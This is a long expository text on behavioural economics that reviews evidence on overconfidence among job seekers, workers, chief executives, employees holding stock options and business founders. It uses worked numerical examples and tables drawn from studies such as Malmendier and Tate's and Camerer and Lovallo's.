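An optimistic baseline belief can lead a job seeker to spend savings too quickly. Suppose Lena has $2,100 in savings and expects to find work in seven weeks, so she spends $300 of it a week. The search takes 21 weeks, and she has nothing left for the last 14. If she had known how long it would take, she could have spent $100 a week.

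Now suppose another hour of searching would raise her chance of finding a job by 2 percentage points, but she thinks it would add only 1. If a job is worth $2,000 to her, the hour is worth $40, but she values it at $20, so she won't search if the effort costs her $30. This is a pessimistic control belief, and she could hold it while being too optimistic about her chances overall. In Spinnewijn's data, people who searched more intensively expected to find work about two weeks sooner, and actually found it more than three weeks sooner. That fits pessimism about control, but the difference was only marginally significant, and people who search hard may differ in other ways.

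When beliefs are correct, a standard rule for setting unemployment benefits in Spinnewijn's model is:

[u′(unemployed) − u′(employed)] / u′(employed) = ε

Here u′ is the value of an extra dollar to a person in each situation, and ε is the percentage by which unemployment lengthens when benefits rise by 1%. If an extra dollar is worth 50% more to people when they are unemployed and ε is 0.5, benefits are at the right level.

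Job seekers' optimism adds one advantage and one disadvantage to unemployment benefits. Higher benefits let an optimist run down her savings more slowly, but they also reduce her search effort, which may already be too low. Optimists also respond less to benefits in the distant future because they do not expect to need them. A government can therefore pay more to the long-term unemployed without much discouraging new job seekers from searching, and the best policy may be to raise benefits the longer someone is unemployed. This conclusion is theoretical, and it depends on the newly unemployed being optimistic, which they were in Spinnewijn's survey but not in the New York Fed's.

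### Workers who underestimate other employers

Workers can also be too pessimistic. In *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options*, Jäger, Roth and colleagues (2024) asked German employees how their pay would change if they had to leave their job and find another in the same occupation within three months. The researchers compared the answers with records of what happened to the pay of former coworkers who had been unemployed between jobs, since these people had probably not chosen to leave.

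The median worker expected no change in pay from moving to another employer. Workers whose coworkers' experience suggested a 10% gain expected only about 1 percentage point more than workers whose coworkers' experience suggested no gain. Underestimation was concentrated in low-paying firms. Workers at firms around the 25th percentile of pay underestimated their pay elsewhere by about 10 percentage points.

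The coworkers might have had different skills, and a few unusual moves could distort a firm's average. Jäger and colleagues gave less weight to imprecise averages and got similar results when they predicted each worker's pay from a wider set of job changes. They also asked workers where their pay ranked within their occupation, which could be checked directly against the records. 51% placed themselves in the middle fifth, where only 20% belonged.

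People may stay at low-paying firms because they like the job, but that less naturally explains why they give wrong answers about pay. To test whether beliefs affect plans, the researchers told a random group in a separate online survey what similar workers earned. These people revised their beliefs about what they could earn elsewhere. Each 10-point increase in that expected pay raised their stated chance of quitting by 2.6 points. The survey recorded only intentions, not whether anyone left.

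Pessimism about other employers, like the truck drivers' optimism about their own job, makes staying look better than it is.

Filip Rozsypal and Kathrin Schlafmann found that poorer American households were too pessimistic about the growth of their income, and richer households were too optimistic. Both errors can arise if people overestimate how long their present income will last. Suppose two households normally earn $50,000, but this year one earns $40,000 and the other $60,000. If half of each gap usually closes within a year, they should expect $45,000 and $55,000 next year. If they think only a quarter will close, they expect $42,500 and $57,500.

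Poorer people can still be too optimistic about employment. Balleer, Duernecker and colleagues, in *The Effects of Biased Labor Market Expectations*, found that American households were substantially too optimistic about their chances of finding and keeping work, especially high-school graduates. A person can therefore overestimate her chance of having a job next year while underestimating how much her pay would grow.

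### Would correcting these beliefs help?

Mueller and colleagues simulated a job market in which people decide which offers to accept. Someone who knows she will get few offers should accept a lower wage, which shortens her search. If she overrates her chances, she holds out too long. In the simulation, correcting people's beliefs about their chances reduced the share of job seekers who were unemployed for more than six months by 2 to 3 percentage points. This effect is modest, and the simulation assumes that people fully accept the correct figures.

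Information does not always have a lasting effect, as the truck drivers showed. But Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Michèle Belot and co-authors in which tailored information changed the range of jobs people looked for, and one by Steffen Altmann and co-authors in which information improved job seekers' chances of finding work. Such advice may help by suggesting better ways to search, even if it does not change how optimistic people are.

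## Do managers and employees overrate their own firms?

A chief executive's private view of her company is harder to check than a truck driver's forecast of his mileage, which can be compared with company records. She rarely records her view, and the company's results depend on much besides her. Economists first inferred such views from what executives did with their own money. Later, researchers asked managers for forecasts, and some companies let their staff bet on future outcomes. Managers are too certain of their sales forecasts, but the forecasts are not too optimistic on average.

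### Stock options as evidence of belief

Companies pay chief executives partly in stock options. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. If that price was $20 and the share now trades at $50, the executive can buy the share, sell it and keep $30. American executives' options typically last ten years, and they can use all of them after about four.

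An outside investor gains little by exercising an option early, since she can spread her money over many companies while she waits. An executive cannot sell her options or offset their risk by betting against her company's shares, and her pay and reputation already depend on the company. If she dislikes risk, she should exercise her options once the gain is large enough and invest the money elsewhere.

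Suppose Omar has an option with one year left and $20 of other savings. He can take $30 now. If he waits, the share will end the year at $75 or $30 with equal chances, giving him $55 or $10, an average of $32.50. If his utility from total wealth w is −1/w², a common way to describe moderate risk aversion, waiting is worth about $19 to him, so he should take the $30. He would wait only if he thought the share had more than a 76% chance of reaching $75.

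Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, treated this kind of waiting as a sign of overconfidence. They used records of the options and shares held by chief executives at 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994, and built three measures:

- A "Longholder" kept an option into its final year. In later work they also required the share price to be at least 40% above the option's price at the start of that year.
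- A "Holder 67" executive repeatedly kept options past their fifth year although the share price had risen by more than 67%.
- A "Net Buyer" bought company shares in more years than she sold them during her first five years in the data.

The thresholds come from a model of when a risk-averse executive should exercise stock options. For the typical option that Longholders kept into its last year, the stock price was already 253% above the exercise price, so the exact threshold matters little for them.

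The measures identify different people. Longholder picked out 85 of 661 executives, Holder 67 picked out 58 of the 113 who could qualify, and Net Buyer picked out 97 of 158. The correlation was 0.25 between Longholder and Holder 67, and only 0.06 between Net Buyer and Holder 67. If all three reflect the same belief, at least some do so very imprecisely.

Waiting to exercise stock options points to overestimation rather than overprecision. An option is worth more when the share price could move a long way, because its owner gains from a rise and can let the option lapse after a deep fall. An executive who was too sure of the future price would therefore value waiting less. General optimism about the economy would not explain waiting either, since an executive could act on it by buying shares in other companies.

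### Investment and mergers

In Malmendier and Tate's model, an overconfident chief executive overestimates the return on new investment by a fraction Δ. If the company has enough cash, she keeps investing until

R′(I) = 1 / (1 + Δ)

where R′(I) is what the last dollar invested brings back. She should stop when it brings back exactly one dollar. If Δ is 20%, she goes on until it brings back 83 cents.

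Having to sell shares restrains her, because she thinks investors undervalue them. Suppose a company has assets worth $55 million, and a project costing $50 million would bring back $45 million. The chief executive thinks it would bring back $54 million:

| Value to existing shareholders | Company has $50 million in cash | Company must sell new shares |
|---|---|---|
| Without the project | $105 million | $55 million |
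| With the project, as she sees it | $109 million | $54.5 million |
| With the project, in fact | $100 million | $50 million |
| Her decision | Goes ahead | Refuses |

In the right-hand column, the new shareholders pay half of what the company will really be worth, so they demand half of the company. She thinks that is too much and drops the project.

Her investment should therefore rise and fall with the company's cash. Malmendier and Tate found that for each extra dollar of cash flow, Holder 67 executives increased investment by about 23 cents more than other executives. For Longholders, the difference was about 50 cents in the fifth of companies that depended most on selling shares, and it was not statistically significant in the others.

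An executive who overrates what she could do with another company will want to buy it, but if she also overrates her own company, she won't want to pay with shares she considers undervalued. Whether she makes more acquisitions overall depends on which error is larger. DellaVigna's survey reported that Longholders were 55% more likely to make one, while Malmendier and Tate (2008), *Who makes acquisitions?*, gives 65%. Both figures come from the same data. Longholders made an acquisition in 108 of 662 company-years (16.3%), which is 55% higher than the rate for other executives, 343 of 3,249 (10.6%). The 65% figure compares the odds, or years with an acquisition divided by years without one, which were 108/554 for Longholders and 343/2,906 for other executives.

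In companies with plenty of cash, longholders' odds of making an acquisition were about twice those of other executives, compared with about 1.55 times in other companies. The theory predicts a larger ratio in cash-rich companies, but the difference between the two ratios could be due to chance.

Investors also liked Longholders' acquisitions less. Over the three days around an announcement, the buyer's shares fell by 0.90% relative to the market when a Longholder was in charge and by 0.12% otherwise. Malmendier and Tate estimated the extra loss at $7.7 million a bid. Investors' initial reaction to a deal may not match how it eventually turned out.

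If overconfidence explains bad acquisitions, the usual remedy of paying executives in shares will fail. Shares should discourage an executive from wasting the owners' money on purpose, but an overconfident executive already believes she is making the owners richer. Malmendier and Tate therefore suggest relying on debt, which limits the cash she can spend, and on independent directors.

### Could late exercisers have another reason?

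Omar might be waiting because he knows about a promising new product, in which case waiting should pay off. Malmendier and Tate compared what Longholders received with what they would have had if they had cashed in one to five years earlier and invested in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. On average, the Longholders would have done slightly better by cashing in early, though none of the differences were statistically significant. In the investment study, executives who kept options past the 67% threshold beat the index only 46% of the time.

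Returns varied so much that this comparison could miss a modest advantage. Malmendier and Tate therefore separated Longholders who had mostly gained by waiting from those who had not. The link with acquisitions was statistically significant only for those who had not gained, who clearly had no useful inside knowledge. The difference between the two groups was not significant, so some of those who had gained may have been well informed.

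Taste for risk is harder to rule out. If Omar did not mind risk, he would wait even if he correctly believed that the chance of $75 was 50%, because waiting brings $2.50 more on average. Malmendier and Tate reply that an executive who tolerates risk should still choose good acquisitions, and investors thought Longholders chose bad ones. Such an executive would also have no special reason to buy companies in other industries, because that tends to spread risk. Longholders' odds of buying in other industries were about 2.5 times those of other executives, while their odds of buying within their own industry were not significantly higher. The evidence on how they paid is less clear. Longholders were slightly more likely than other executives to pay in cash, but after allowing for other differences, the gap was significant only in companies whose shares looked cheap for their industry.

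Keeping options also postpones income tax, which could explain why executives hold them but not why they buy other companies. An executive might also keep her options to signal to investors that the company has good prospects, but investors who believed the signal should have welcomed her acquisitions. They reacted worst, with an average share price fall of 1.6%, to bids made after she had already held an option to the end of its term, when keeping that option could no longer signal anything. Malmendier and Tate concede that investors might have reacted even more harshly if these executives had cashed in their options, which nobody can observe.

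They also built a measure that does not depend on options. They counted newspaper and magazine articles that called an executive "confident" or "optimistic" and those that used words such as "cautious" or "frugal". Executives with more articles of the first kind than the second had about 1.8 times the odds of making their first acquisition at any given time. But the press measure's correlation with Longholder was only 0.1. In 55% of the "confident" articles, the executive herself expressed the confidence, and she may do that in public whatever she privately believes.

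### A trait of the person or a feature of the firm?

Malmendier and Tate mostly treat overconfidence as a lasting trait. Some of their evidence compares successive chief executives of the same company. At Colgate-Palmolive, Keith Crane never held an option to its final year and made no acquisitions in the four years the data cover. His successor, Reuben Mark, held some options to their final year and made four acquisitions in eleven years. Such comparisons rule out permanent differences between companies as an explanation, but a company's prospects can also improve when a new chief executive arrives.

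In an undated working paper, *Does CEO's Holding of Vested Options Measure Overconfidence?*, Bayat, Salehnejad and Kawalek followed executives who moved between companies. Of 35 chief executives with at least three years of data at each of two firms, 57% were classified as overconfident at one firm but not the other. Coin tosses would have changed the label for about half of them. Among senior executives generally, the label changed for 258 of 635 (41%).

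Executives whose behaviour changed kept their options at firms with strong cash flow, good growth prospects and little debt, and cashed in at weaker ones. This favours the view that circumstances drive much of the behaviour, but the test has limits. The researchers used Holder 67 because Longholder identified only 12 of the 1,060 executives who had changed firms. They also had to estimate the average price of each executive's options, and errors in that estimate could change a label even if the person's behaviour had not changed. Someone may also be overconfident about one company and not another, just as people's errors differ between laboratory tasks, in which case a label from one company would be weak evidence about the person's behaviour elsewhere.

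Malmendier and Tate (2015), in *Behavioral CEOs*, rebuilt the Longholder measure with newer data. About 40% of chief executives qualified as Longholders, up from about 20% in the older data. Companies granted far more options in the late 1990s, so more executives had the chance to hold one for too long. They also calculated the measure from two databases that should have agreed, and found a correlation of 0.56 between the results. They warn that the measure may become impractical if companies keep moving away from option pay.

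Low ability could also explain the results. A chief executive who cannot work out when to exercise stock options might also treat the company's cash as a budget to spend. Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2022), in *What is CEO overconfidence?*, tested this with reports from four-hour interviews by a firm that assesses candidates for top jobs. The interviewers rated 67 people who led public companies, nine of whom were Longholders. Longholders scored lower on general ability, analytical skills, listening and openness to criticism. Even after controlling for ability, the researchers found that investment depended more on cash at Longholders' companies than at others. They conclude that the Longholder measure captures something besides low ability, but nine people is a small sample, and the interviewers did not rate overconfidence itself.

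### What managers say when researchers ask

Chief executives often publish forecasts of their companies' earnings, and some researchers use these forecasts to measure beliefs. But an executive may raise a public forecast to please investors, or lower it to make it easier to beat. Confidential surveys avoid much of this problem.

Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey (2013) used ten years of surveys in which American finance chiefs forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500. Each gave a low figure, which they thought the return had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure, which they thought it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The return should therefore have fallen between the two figures 80% of the time, but it did so in only 36% of the more than 13,300 forecasts. If the forecasts were centred correctly and returns followed a bell curve, the ranges were a little over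 a third as wide as they should have been.

The forecasts provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, as with new firms that face the same recession. Everyone answering in the same quarter was predicting the same return, and ten years provide only about ten separate one-year returns. A gap of 44 percentage points is still hard to attribute to bad luck, especially since overprecision also appeared in Moore and Healy's quizzes. The finance chiefs lowered the bottom of their ranges in uncertain times, but not by enough, and returns fell outside their ranges most often in those periods.

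Finance chiefs who were overprecise about the stock market, giving narrow ranges in their forecasts, also tended to give narrow ranges for their own companies' prospects. Their companies invested and borrowed more. This is a correlation, and companies that already borrowed heavily may have attracted such finance chiefs.

Jose Maria Barrero (2022) used a survey in which American managers gave a whole distribution for their own company's sales growth over the next year. This makes it possible to distinguish errors of level, precision and reaction to news. Suppose that a company's sales grow by 6% on average after a good year and by 2% after a bad one, and that growth lands within eight points of those figures 80% of the time:

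| Manager | Forecast after a good year | Forecast after a bad year | Stated 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct beliefs | 6% | 2% | 8 points either way |
| Too hopeful | 9% | 5% | 8 points either way |
| Too precise | 6% | 2% | 3 points either way |
| Overreacts to news | 9% | −1% | 8 points either way |

Barrero found that managers were not too optimistic on average, but their forecast ranges were too narrow, and they expected recent good or bad results to last longer than they did. In a model fitted to these findings, managers hired and fired too much in response to temporary changes, which cost a typical company about 2% of its value. The 2% estimate depends on the model, but the forecast findings come directly from comparing managers' answers with results.

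In the table, the manager who overreacts is right on average across good and bad years. A researcher who observed her only after good years would call her an optimist. The option measures come close to this, because an executive can qualify as a Longholder or a Holder 67 only after the share price has risen a lot. Some of the executives whom Malmendier and Tate classify as overconfident may expect a good run to last. This would fit Bayat and colleagues' finding that the same people cash in at weaker firms.

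Averages can also hide differences between managers. Many managers in one chain of stores remembered better past results than they had achieved, so regular feedback may not keep forecasts accurate.

### Betting inside the company

In Google's internal prediction markets, employees traded securities that each paid $1 if a particular event happened. In a 2008 study that DellaVigna's survey reports, Bo Cowgill, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz looked at markets with two possible outcomes, one of them better for Google. Securities on the better outcome traded at 45.6 cents and paid 19.9 cents on average, a 56% loss for someone who bought them all. Securities on events unrelated to Google were priced correctly on average, so the traders were not bad at forecasting in general.

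Risk aversion should have pushed these prices in the other direction. An employee whose job and shares depend on Google could insure herself by betting on bad news, which would make good-news securities cheaper. Some employees may still enjoy betting on their own side or want to seem loyal, which could explain part of the gap. The outcomes may also have been linked, since one disappointing quarter could make several securities worthless at once.

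Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) later compared the markets at Google with those at Ford and at an unnamed producer of basic materials. Prices at all three were fairly accurate. Their average squared error was up to 25% lower than that of the companies' own expert forecasts, which makes a typical miss up to about 13% smaller. Optimism was the main error at Google but was not a general feature of company markets. The errors tended to shrink over time, as experienced and successful traders bet against them and less skilled traders left. The early Google figures are therefore a poor guide to how much employees in general overrate their employers.

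A few good traders can correct a price while their colleagues remain too hopeful, so better prices do not mean that the whole workforce became more realistic. Those colleagues still decide whether to stay in their jobs and what pay to accept.

### Why give stock options to ordinary employees?

In 1999, American public companies granted options worth over $400 per employee, or about 1% of pay, according to figures from Paul Oyer and Scott Schaefer that DellaVigna cites. Options can motivate a chief executive, but they are a weak incentive for other employees. If an employee's extra effort adds $1,000 to the company's value and her options cover 0.001% of its shares, she gains about one cent.

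Employees' optimism is another reason to grant options, just as optimism was a reason for Nora's employer to replace part of her salary with a bonus. If an option costs the company $5 to grant and Petra, an employee, thinks it is worth $8, the company can save as much as $3 by granting it in place of salary. DellaVigna finds this plausible partly because people who think highly of a company are more likely to work there. Founders may be the extreme case of this.

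The objection to the idea that companies gain by paying optimistic employees in shares is that the employees can buy shares themselves. If a share trades at $50 and Petra thinks it is worth $60, she won't give up $55 of salary for one, because she can take the salary, buy the share and keep $5. The company then gains nothing from her optimism, however strong it is.

Nittai Bergman and Dirk Jenter (2007) identified two cases in which a company can profit by granting options to employees who overrate it. In the first, employees prefer the options to anything they can buy on the market. The options last for years and cannot be traded, and employees may find no close substitute elsewhere. In the second, the shares are overpriced. If a share trading at $50 is really worth $40, the company can replace $50 of salary with that share, even though employees could buy the same share for $50, and its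 long-term shareholders gain $10.

Bergman and Jenter found that companies used option pay most when employees were likely to be too optimistic about the shares. This fits the finding that employees put more of their retirement savings into their employer's shares after those shares have done well. But good past performance may also mean that a company is growing quickly and wants to save cash or keep its staff, and either would be a reason to grant employees options even if their beliefs are accurate.

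Oyer and Schaefer found evidence against incentives as the reason for these option grants. It was consistent both with optimistic employees choosing such companies and with companies trying to keep their staff. An employee who leaves early usually loses the options she cannot yet exercise. When an industry booms, her options rise in value just as rival employers start to offer more, so the company does not have to renegotiate her pay. She could value the options correctly and still stay because of them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to ask employees what they think their options are worth.

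## Do people start businesses because they overestimate their chances?

Founders have even more reason than employees to think well of their firms, because they chose to create them. Yet only 33.6% of new businesses survive for ten years, according to US government figures cited in *Explaining excess entry in winner-take-all markets* (Laferrière, Staubli and Thöni, 2022).

Founders could fail on that scale even if they judged their chances correctly. *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999) gives two possible reasons. Some firms may enter a market for a quick profit and then leave, and others may be long shots that usually lose money but occasionally make a great deal. A third explanation is that many founders overrate themselves or underestimate the competition, and Camerer and Lovallo designed an experiment to test it.

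### A market in the laboratory

Groups of 12 to 16 people, each starting with $10, decided at the same time whether to enter a market. The experimenters announced the market's capacity, which was 2, 4, 6 or 8. The top-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and the rest lost $10. With a capacity of four, for example, the winners earned $20, $15, $10 and $5. People who stayed out kept their $10.

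If E people enter a market with capacity c, and E is at least c, together they earn:

50 − 10 · (E − c)

So if ten people enter a market with room for four, they lose $10 between them, or $1 each on average.

Each group played 12 rounds in which a random draw set the ranks and 12 in which ranks depended on skill, either at puzzles or at a quiz on sports and current events. Players made all their decisions before taking the test and learned their ranks only at the end.

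The random rounds rule out a taste for risk as an explanation. Suppose Rosa expects ten entrants in a market with room for four. If she thinks she is equally likely to take any rank, she loses $1 on average by entering either kind of round. Someone who enters for the enjoyment of gambling should enter both kinds, so if Rosa enters only when skill sets the ranks, she probably expects to rank high, although a preference for control would have the same effect.

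Rosa might also enter because she underestimates how many rivals she will face. To test this explanation, the experimenters paid players for correctly forecasting the number of entrants in each round. This was not the main reason players entered. They tended to expect that other entrants would lose money but that they themselves would not.

In half the sessions, the invitation said that pay would depend on knowledge of sports and current events, so people who were confident about those subjects could volunteer. The table shows the entrants' average total profit per round, along with the results of a later repetition by Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*:

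| Study and invitation | Luck sets ranks | Skill sets ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Camerer and Lovallo, ordinary invitation | $19.79 | $10.83 |
| Camerer and Lovallo, invitation mentioned skill | $13.96 | −$13.13 |
| Danková and Servátka, ordinary invitation | $25.21 | $23.75 |
| Danková and Servátka, invitation mentioned skill | $33.33 | $28.54 |

Each entrant beyond the capacity costs the group $10. The group's earnings in the original study therefore imply that, when payoffs depended on skill, about one extra person entered per round after an ordinary invitation, and nearly three when people had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. The volunteers seem to have forgotten that their rivals had signed up for the same reason, which Camerer and Lovallo called reference group neglect.

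Danková and Servátka repeated the game with 118 participants in New Zealand, half of them women, because six of the eight original sessions had included only men. Profits were again lower when skill set the ranks, but the difference was small and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.19). It was marginally significant (p = 0.08) when they left out two sessions in which the capacities had come in different orders. Volunteering did not significantly widen the difference. They found no effect in a second experiment, which used an addition task that favoured neither sex.

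Danková and Servátka conclude that the original finding does not extend to mixed groups. Women who had volunteered entered less often than men, which was sensible because they did worse on the sports quiz. But the skill rounds did not raise entry by significantly different amounts for men and women, so the presence of women may not be why the effect shrank. Each version of the game had only eight sessions, and players in the same session share many of the same influences. The original estimate may have been unusually large.

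### Easy markets and hard ones

Moore and Healy found that people tend to rank themselves too high on easy tasks and too low on hard ones. If beliefs about rank drive entry, easy markets should attract too many people and hard markets too few. Cain, Moore and Haran tested this in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry* (2015) with 160 people in blocks of 40. Everyone took an easy quiz and a hard one, then chose which to compete on. Each quiz had one prize, and people who ranked higher among those competing for it had a better chance of winning.

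One prize was $90 and the other $45. If people cared only about money, about two thirds should have gone for the larger prize, which would have made the two markets equally attractive:

| | Easy quiz pays $90, hard quiz $45 | Easy quiz pays $45, hard quiz $90 |
|---|---|---|
| Share who should choose the easy quiz | 67% | 33% |
| Share who did | 70% | 64% |
| Average expected winnings, easy quiz | $3.21 | $1.76 |
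| Average expected winnings, hard quiz | $3.75 | $6.21 |

Entry was close to the efficient level when the easy quiz paid more. When the hard quiz paid more, far too many people still chose the easy one. In total, 107 people competed on the easy quiz, and 74 of them would have had higher expected winnings on the hard one.

People who chose to compete on the hard quiz differed from those who chose the easy one in how they thought they compared with others, although both groups thought they had scored higher on the easy quiz. The evidence that these comparisons mattered was fairly weak in the first experiment but clearer in a second, in which people could also stay out and take a 10% chance of winning $15. Most (64%) still chose the easy quiz, 21% the hard one and 15% neither. People's estimates of their rank predicted which quiz they chose, but their estimates of their own score did not.

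The 33 people who chose the hard quiz in the second experiment may resemble founders in difficult industries. On average, they had answered 2.3 questions correctly but thought they had answered 5.3. They also thought the average person had scored 5.1, when the actual average was 1.9, so they were broadly right to believe they were slightly ahead. Hard markets can therefore contain confident entrants even when most people underplace themselves, because those who doubt themselves stay away.

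Actual founders also seem to focus more on themselves than on their competitors. *What Competition?* (Moore, Oesch and Zietsma, 2007) compared founders, professionals who had considered starting a firm but had not, and participants in an entry experiment. All three groups explained their decisions mainly by their own competence and paid little attention to the strength of the competition. In the experiment, too many people entered when the task was easy and too few when it was hard.

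Reminding people about their rivals may not keep them out of crowded markets. In the second experiment, Cain and colleagues had half the participants estimate other people's scores and choices before making their own choice. About 65% of them chose the easy quiz, almost the same share as in the other half. In the first experiment, participants had expected the easy market to be more crowded but thought they could beat the competition.

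Cain and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 118 American industries. They asked 277 people at Carnegie Mellon how well they understood what it takes to succeed in each. Industries that people felt they understood had more new firms per existing firm, even after allowing for perceived barriers to entry. But a high rate of entry doesn't necessarily mean that too many firms entered, and people may feel they understand restaurants because they see so many opening.

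### What founders say about their chances

Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 American business owners who had started, bought or inherited their firms within the previous year or so. The owners gave the chances of their own business succeeding and of "any business like yours" succeeding, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Own business | Any similar business |
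|---|---|---|
| Average | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| 7 or more out of 10 | 81% | 39% |
| 10 out of 10 | 33% | 11% |

Sixty-eight percent of owners rated their own chances higher than those of similar businesses, and only 5% rated them lower. Education, experience, starting capital and similar factors explained only about 1% of the variation in owners' stated chances, although better-prepared owners should have been more hopeful.

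Cooper and colleagues reviewed past studies, which had found that between 50% and 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years. The owners had some reason to be more hopeful, because their businesses had already survived a median of 12 months. Suppose 50 of every 100 new firms last five years, and 20 close in the first year. The 80 that remain have a 62.5% chance of lasting five years (50 / 80). Having survived the first year can therefore explain part of the gap between 50% and the owners' 81%, but less than half of it.

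The owners' answers have other weaknesses as a measure of overconfidence. Nobody told them what "succeeding" meant or when it had to happen. An owner who sells at a profit has succeeded, but the old studies count the business as discontinued. The owners had also already committed to their businesses, and the median owner worked at least 60 hours a week. As Cooper and colleagues suggest, some of the optimism may have come after the decision to start a business instead of causing it.

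### How the decision to start a firm selects optimists

*Financial Contracting With Optimistic Entrepreneurs* (Landier and Thesmar, 2006) uses a French government survey that asked founders, in the year they started, about their expected growth. It compares their answers with tax records for up to seven years afterwards. Because the survey questioned founders at the start, the data include many firms that later closed. The sample contained about 23,000 firms, according to *The Implications of Optimism*, a Chicago Booth summary of the research.

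Founders who expected too much at the start tended to expect too much later, and shocks to their industries explained little of the error. Landier and Thesmar think the main cause is selection. Suppose 100 people each have a business idea with a 30% chance of success. Half of them put the chance at 20% and half at 40%, so on average they are right. If starting a business is worthwhile only when the chance is above one third, only those who estimated 40% will start one. The founders will then overestimate their chances by 10 percentage points, although the group as a whole does not.

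Landier and Thesmar's theory predicts three patterns that a general tendency to optimism would not. Educated people tend to have better-paid jobs, so they need a higher estimate of their chances before they will leave to start a business, and educated founders should therefore be more over-optimistic. People who pursue a new idea have less information, so their estimates should vary more and those who become founders should make larger errors. People who take over an existing firm have more information and should make smaller errors. The French data showed all three patterns.

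Founders' overoptimism is still a mistake even if it comes about because only the most hopeful people start firms. A careful person who knew her estimate was rough would move it toward the usual success rate before deciding. If everyone did this correctly, founders' forecasts would be right on average despite this selection.

Optimism also affects how founders borrow. Suppose a lender offers two loans and thinks the business has a 50% chance of doing well:

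| | Long-term loan | Short-term loan |
|---|---|---|
| Lender receives if the business does well | $120 | $105 |
| Lender receives if it does badly | $80 | $95 |
| Average cost if the chance of doing well is 50% | $100 | $100 |
| Average cost if the founder thinks it is 90% | $116 | $104 |

The lender does equally well from either loan. A realistic founder who dislikes risk prefers the long-term loan because it leaves her more money if the business does badly. An optimist prefers the short-term loan because she gives up money only if the business does badly, which she thinks is unlikely. The short-term loan also lets the lender take control early if the business struggles, but an optimist sees no loss in that.

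Founders whose forecasts proved too high used more short-term debt. Firm risk could explain this link, since lenders might refuse long loans to risky firms, which are also more likely to disappoint their founders. But in the published version, Landier and Thesmar (2009) report that the link remained after they allowed for firm risk. They also used founders' forecast errors three years later to predict their initial optimism, and found that this optimism had a large effect on the use of short-term debt. This method assumes that the later errors have no other connection with the first loan, which is hard to verify.

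### Low pay and the option to quit

Running a business seems to pay badly for most owners. Barton Hamilton found in 2000 that the median American who had been in business for ten years earned 35% less than a similar person would have earned in paid work. Tobias Moskowitz and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen reported in 2002 that private businesses had returned no more on average than publicly traded shares, even though the owners of private businesses typically had much of their wealth in a single firm. Landier and Thesmar cite the pair's estimate that owners would need non-monetary benefits worth about 150% of their annual income to make up for the risk.

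Both findings may overstate how poorly business owners do financially. Erik Hurst, Geng Li and Benjamin Pugsley estimated in 2014 that self-employed Americans understate their income in surveys by about 25%. Correcting for that would reduce Hamilton's gap from 35% to about 13%. Katya Kartashova extended Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen's data in 2014 and found that private businesses outperformed public shares after 1998. The low returns may therefore partly reflect the 1990s, when the stock market did unusually well.

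Gustavo Manso argued in 2016 that even low average earnings need not mean that people were wrong to start. Suppose Tess earns $50,000 a year and is considering a business that will pay either $100,000 or $20,000 a year. She will know which after one year, and she plans for ten years. If she could never go back to her job, she would need a 37.5% chance of the good outcome to break even. But if she can return to it after a bad first year, her expected earnings over ten years in thousands of dollars, with q as the chance of the good outcome, are:

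(20 + 80q) + 9 · (50 + 50q) = 470 + 530q

Staying in her job brings Tess 500, so she should try the business if q, her chance of success, is above about 6%. More than nine in ten founders like her could fail even if none of them overestimated their chances.

Manso followed Americans over their careers and found that those who had tried self-employment earned at least as much in the long run as similar people who had not. Many who did badly soon went back to paid work and lost little. High failure rates are therefore weaker evidence that people overestimate their chances when they start businesses. Manso's findings explain Hamilton's result less well, because people who have been in business for ten years are no longer trying it out.

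The experimentation argument depends on founders stopping when the news is bad. In 2007, Thomas Åstebro, Scott Jeffrey and Gordon Adomdza reported on people who had paid a Canadian agency to assess their inventions. Of the inventors the agency had advised to stop, 51% kept spending time on the project and 29% kept spending money. The agency's ratings had predicted commercial failure well.

Inventors who scored higher on a measure of optimism, and those who had already spent more, were more likely to continue. Overconfidence, which the researchers measured separately, had no effect. Continuing could sometimes be reasonable, since an inventor may know more than an assessor, and a few more hours on a hobby are a small sacrifice. Still, the inventors' persistence is better evidence of error than a high failure rate, because they had received information that should have made them quit.

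### Long shots, independence and losses

Åstebro's inventors also illustrate the lottery-ticket explanation. In a 2003 study, he found that only 75 of 1,091 inventions reached the market. Of those 75, six earned returns above 1,400% and 60% lost money. A person who likes a small chance of a huge gain might knowingly accept such odds.

Laferrière and colleagues tested the appeal of long shots in a game without skill. Each student in a group of 14 chose between a sure payment of 45 points and entering a market. In one version, entrants divided the proceeds equally, and in the other, a random draw gave everything to one of them. With six entrants, the market paid 200 points, so each received 33 in the first version and had a one-in-six chance of 200 in the second. People who cared only about the average payoff would have entered both versions in equal numbers, about three or four per round.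 An average of 4.4 entered when they shared the proceeds and 6.1 when one person took everything.

The students were not mistaken about how many others would enter, and the effect did not depend on competing against other people. Laferrière and colleagues attribute it to probability weighting. Someone who treats a one-in-six chance of 200 points as a 22.5% chance will value it as highly as a sure 45 points. This can lead too many people to enter a market even when nobody overrates their own ability.

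A third possible reason people accept low pay is that they value independence, as Clara did with her café. But 150% of a person's income is a lot to pay to be one's own boss, so Landier and Thesmar suspect that part of what looks like a taste for independence is an expectation of profits that never come.

Researchers have also compared people who run businesses with people who do not, using choices with real money:

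- Håkan Holm, Sonja Opper and Victor Nee (2013) tested about 700 Chinese chief executives. They were no more willing than other people to take bets with known or unknown odds, but they were more willing to compete against others and to trust them. This counts against a general taste for risk. It fits confidence about beating rivals, but it also fits a liking for competition.
- Martin Koudstaal, Randolph Sloof and Mirjam van Praag (2016) compared Dutch entrepreneurs with managers and employees, 2,288 people in all. Entrepreneurs described themselves as less averse to risk, but in their paid choices they differed only in minding losses less. That favours a difference in preferences.
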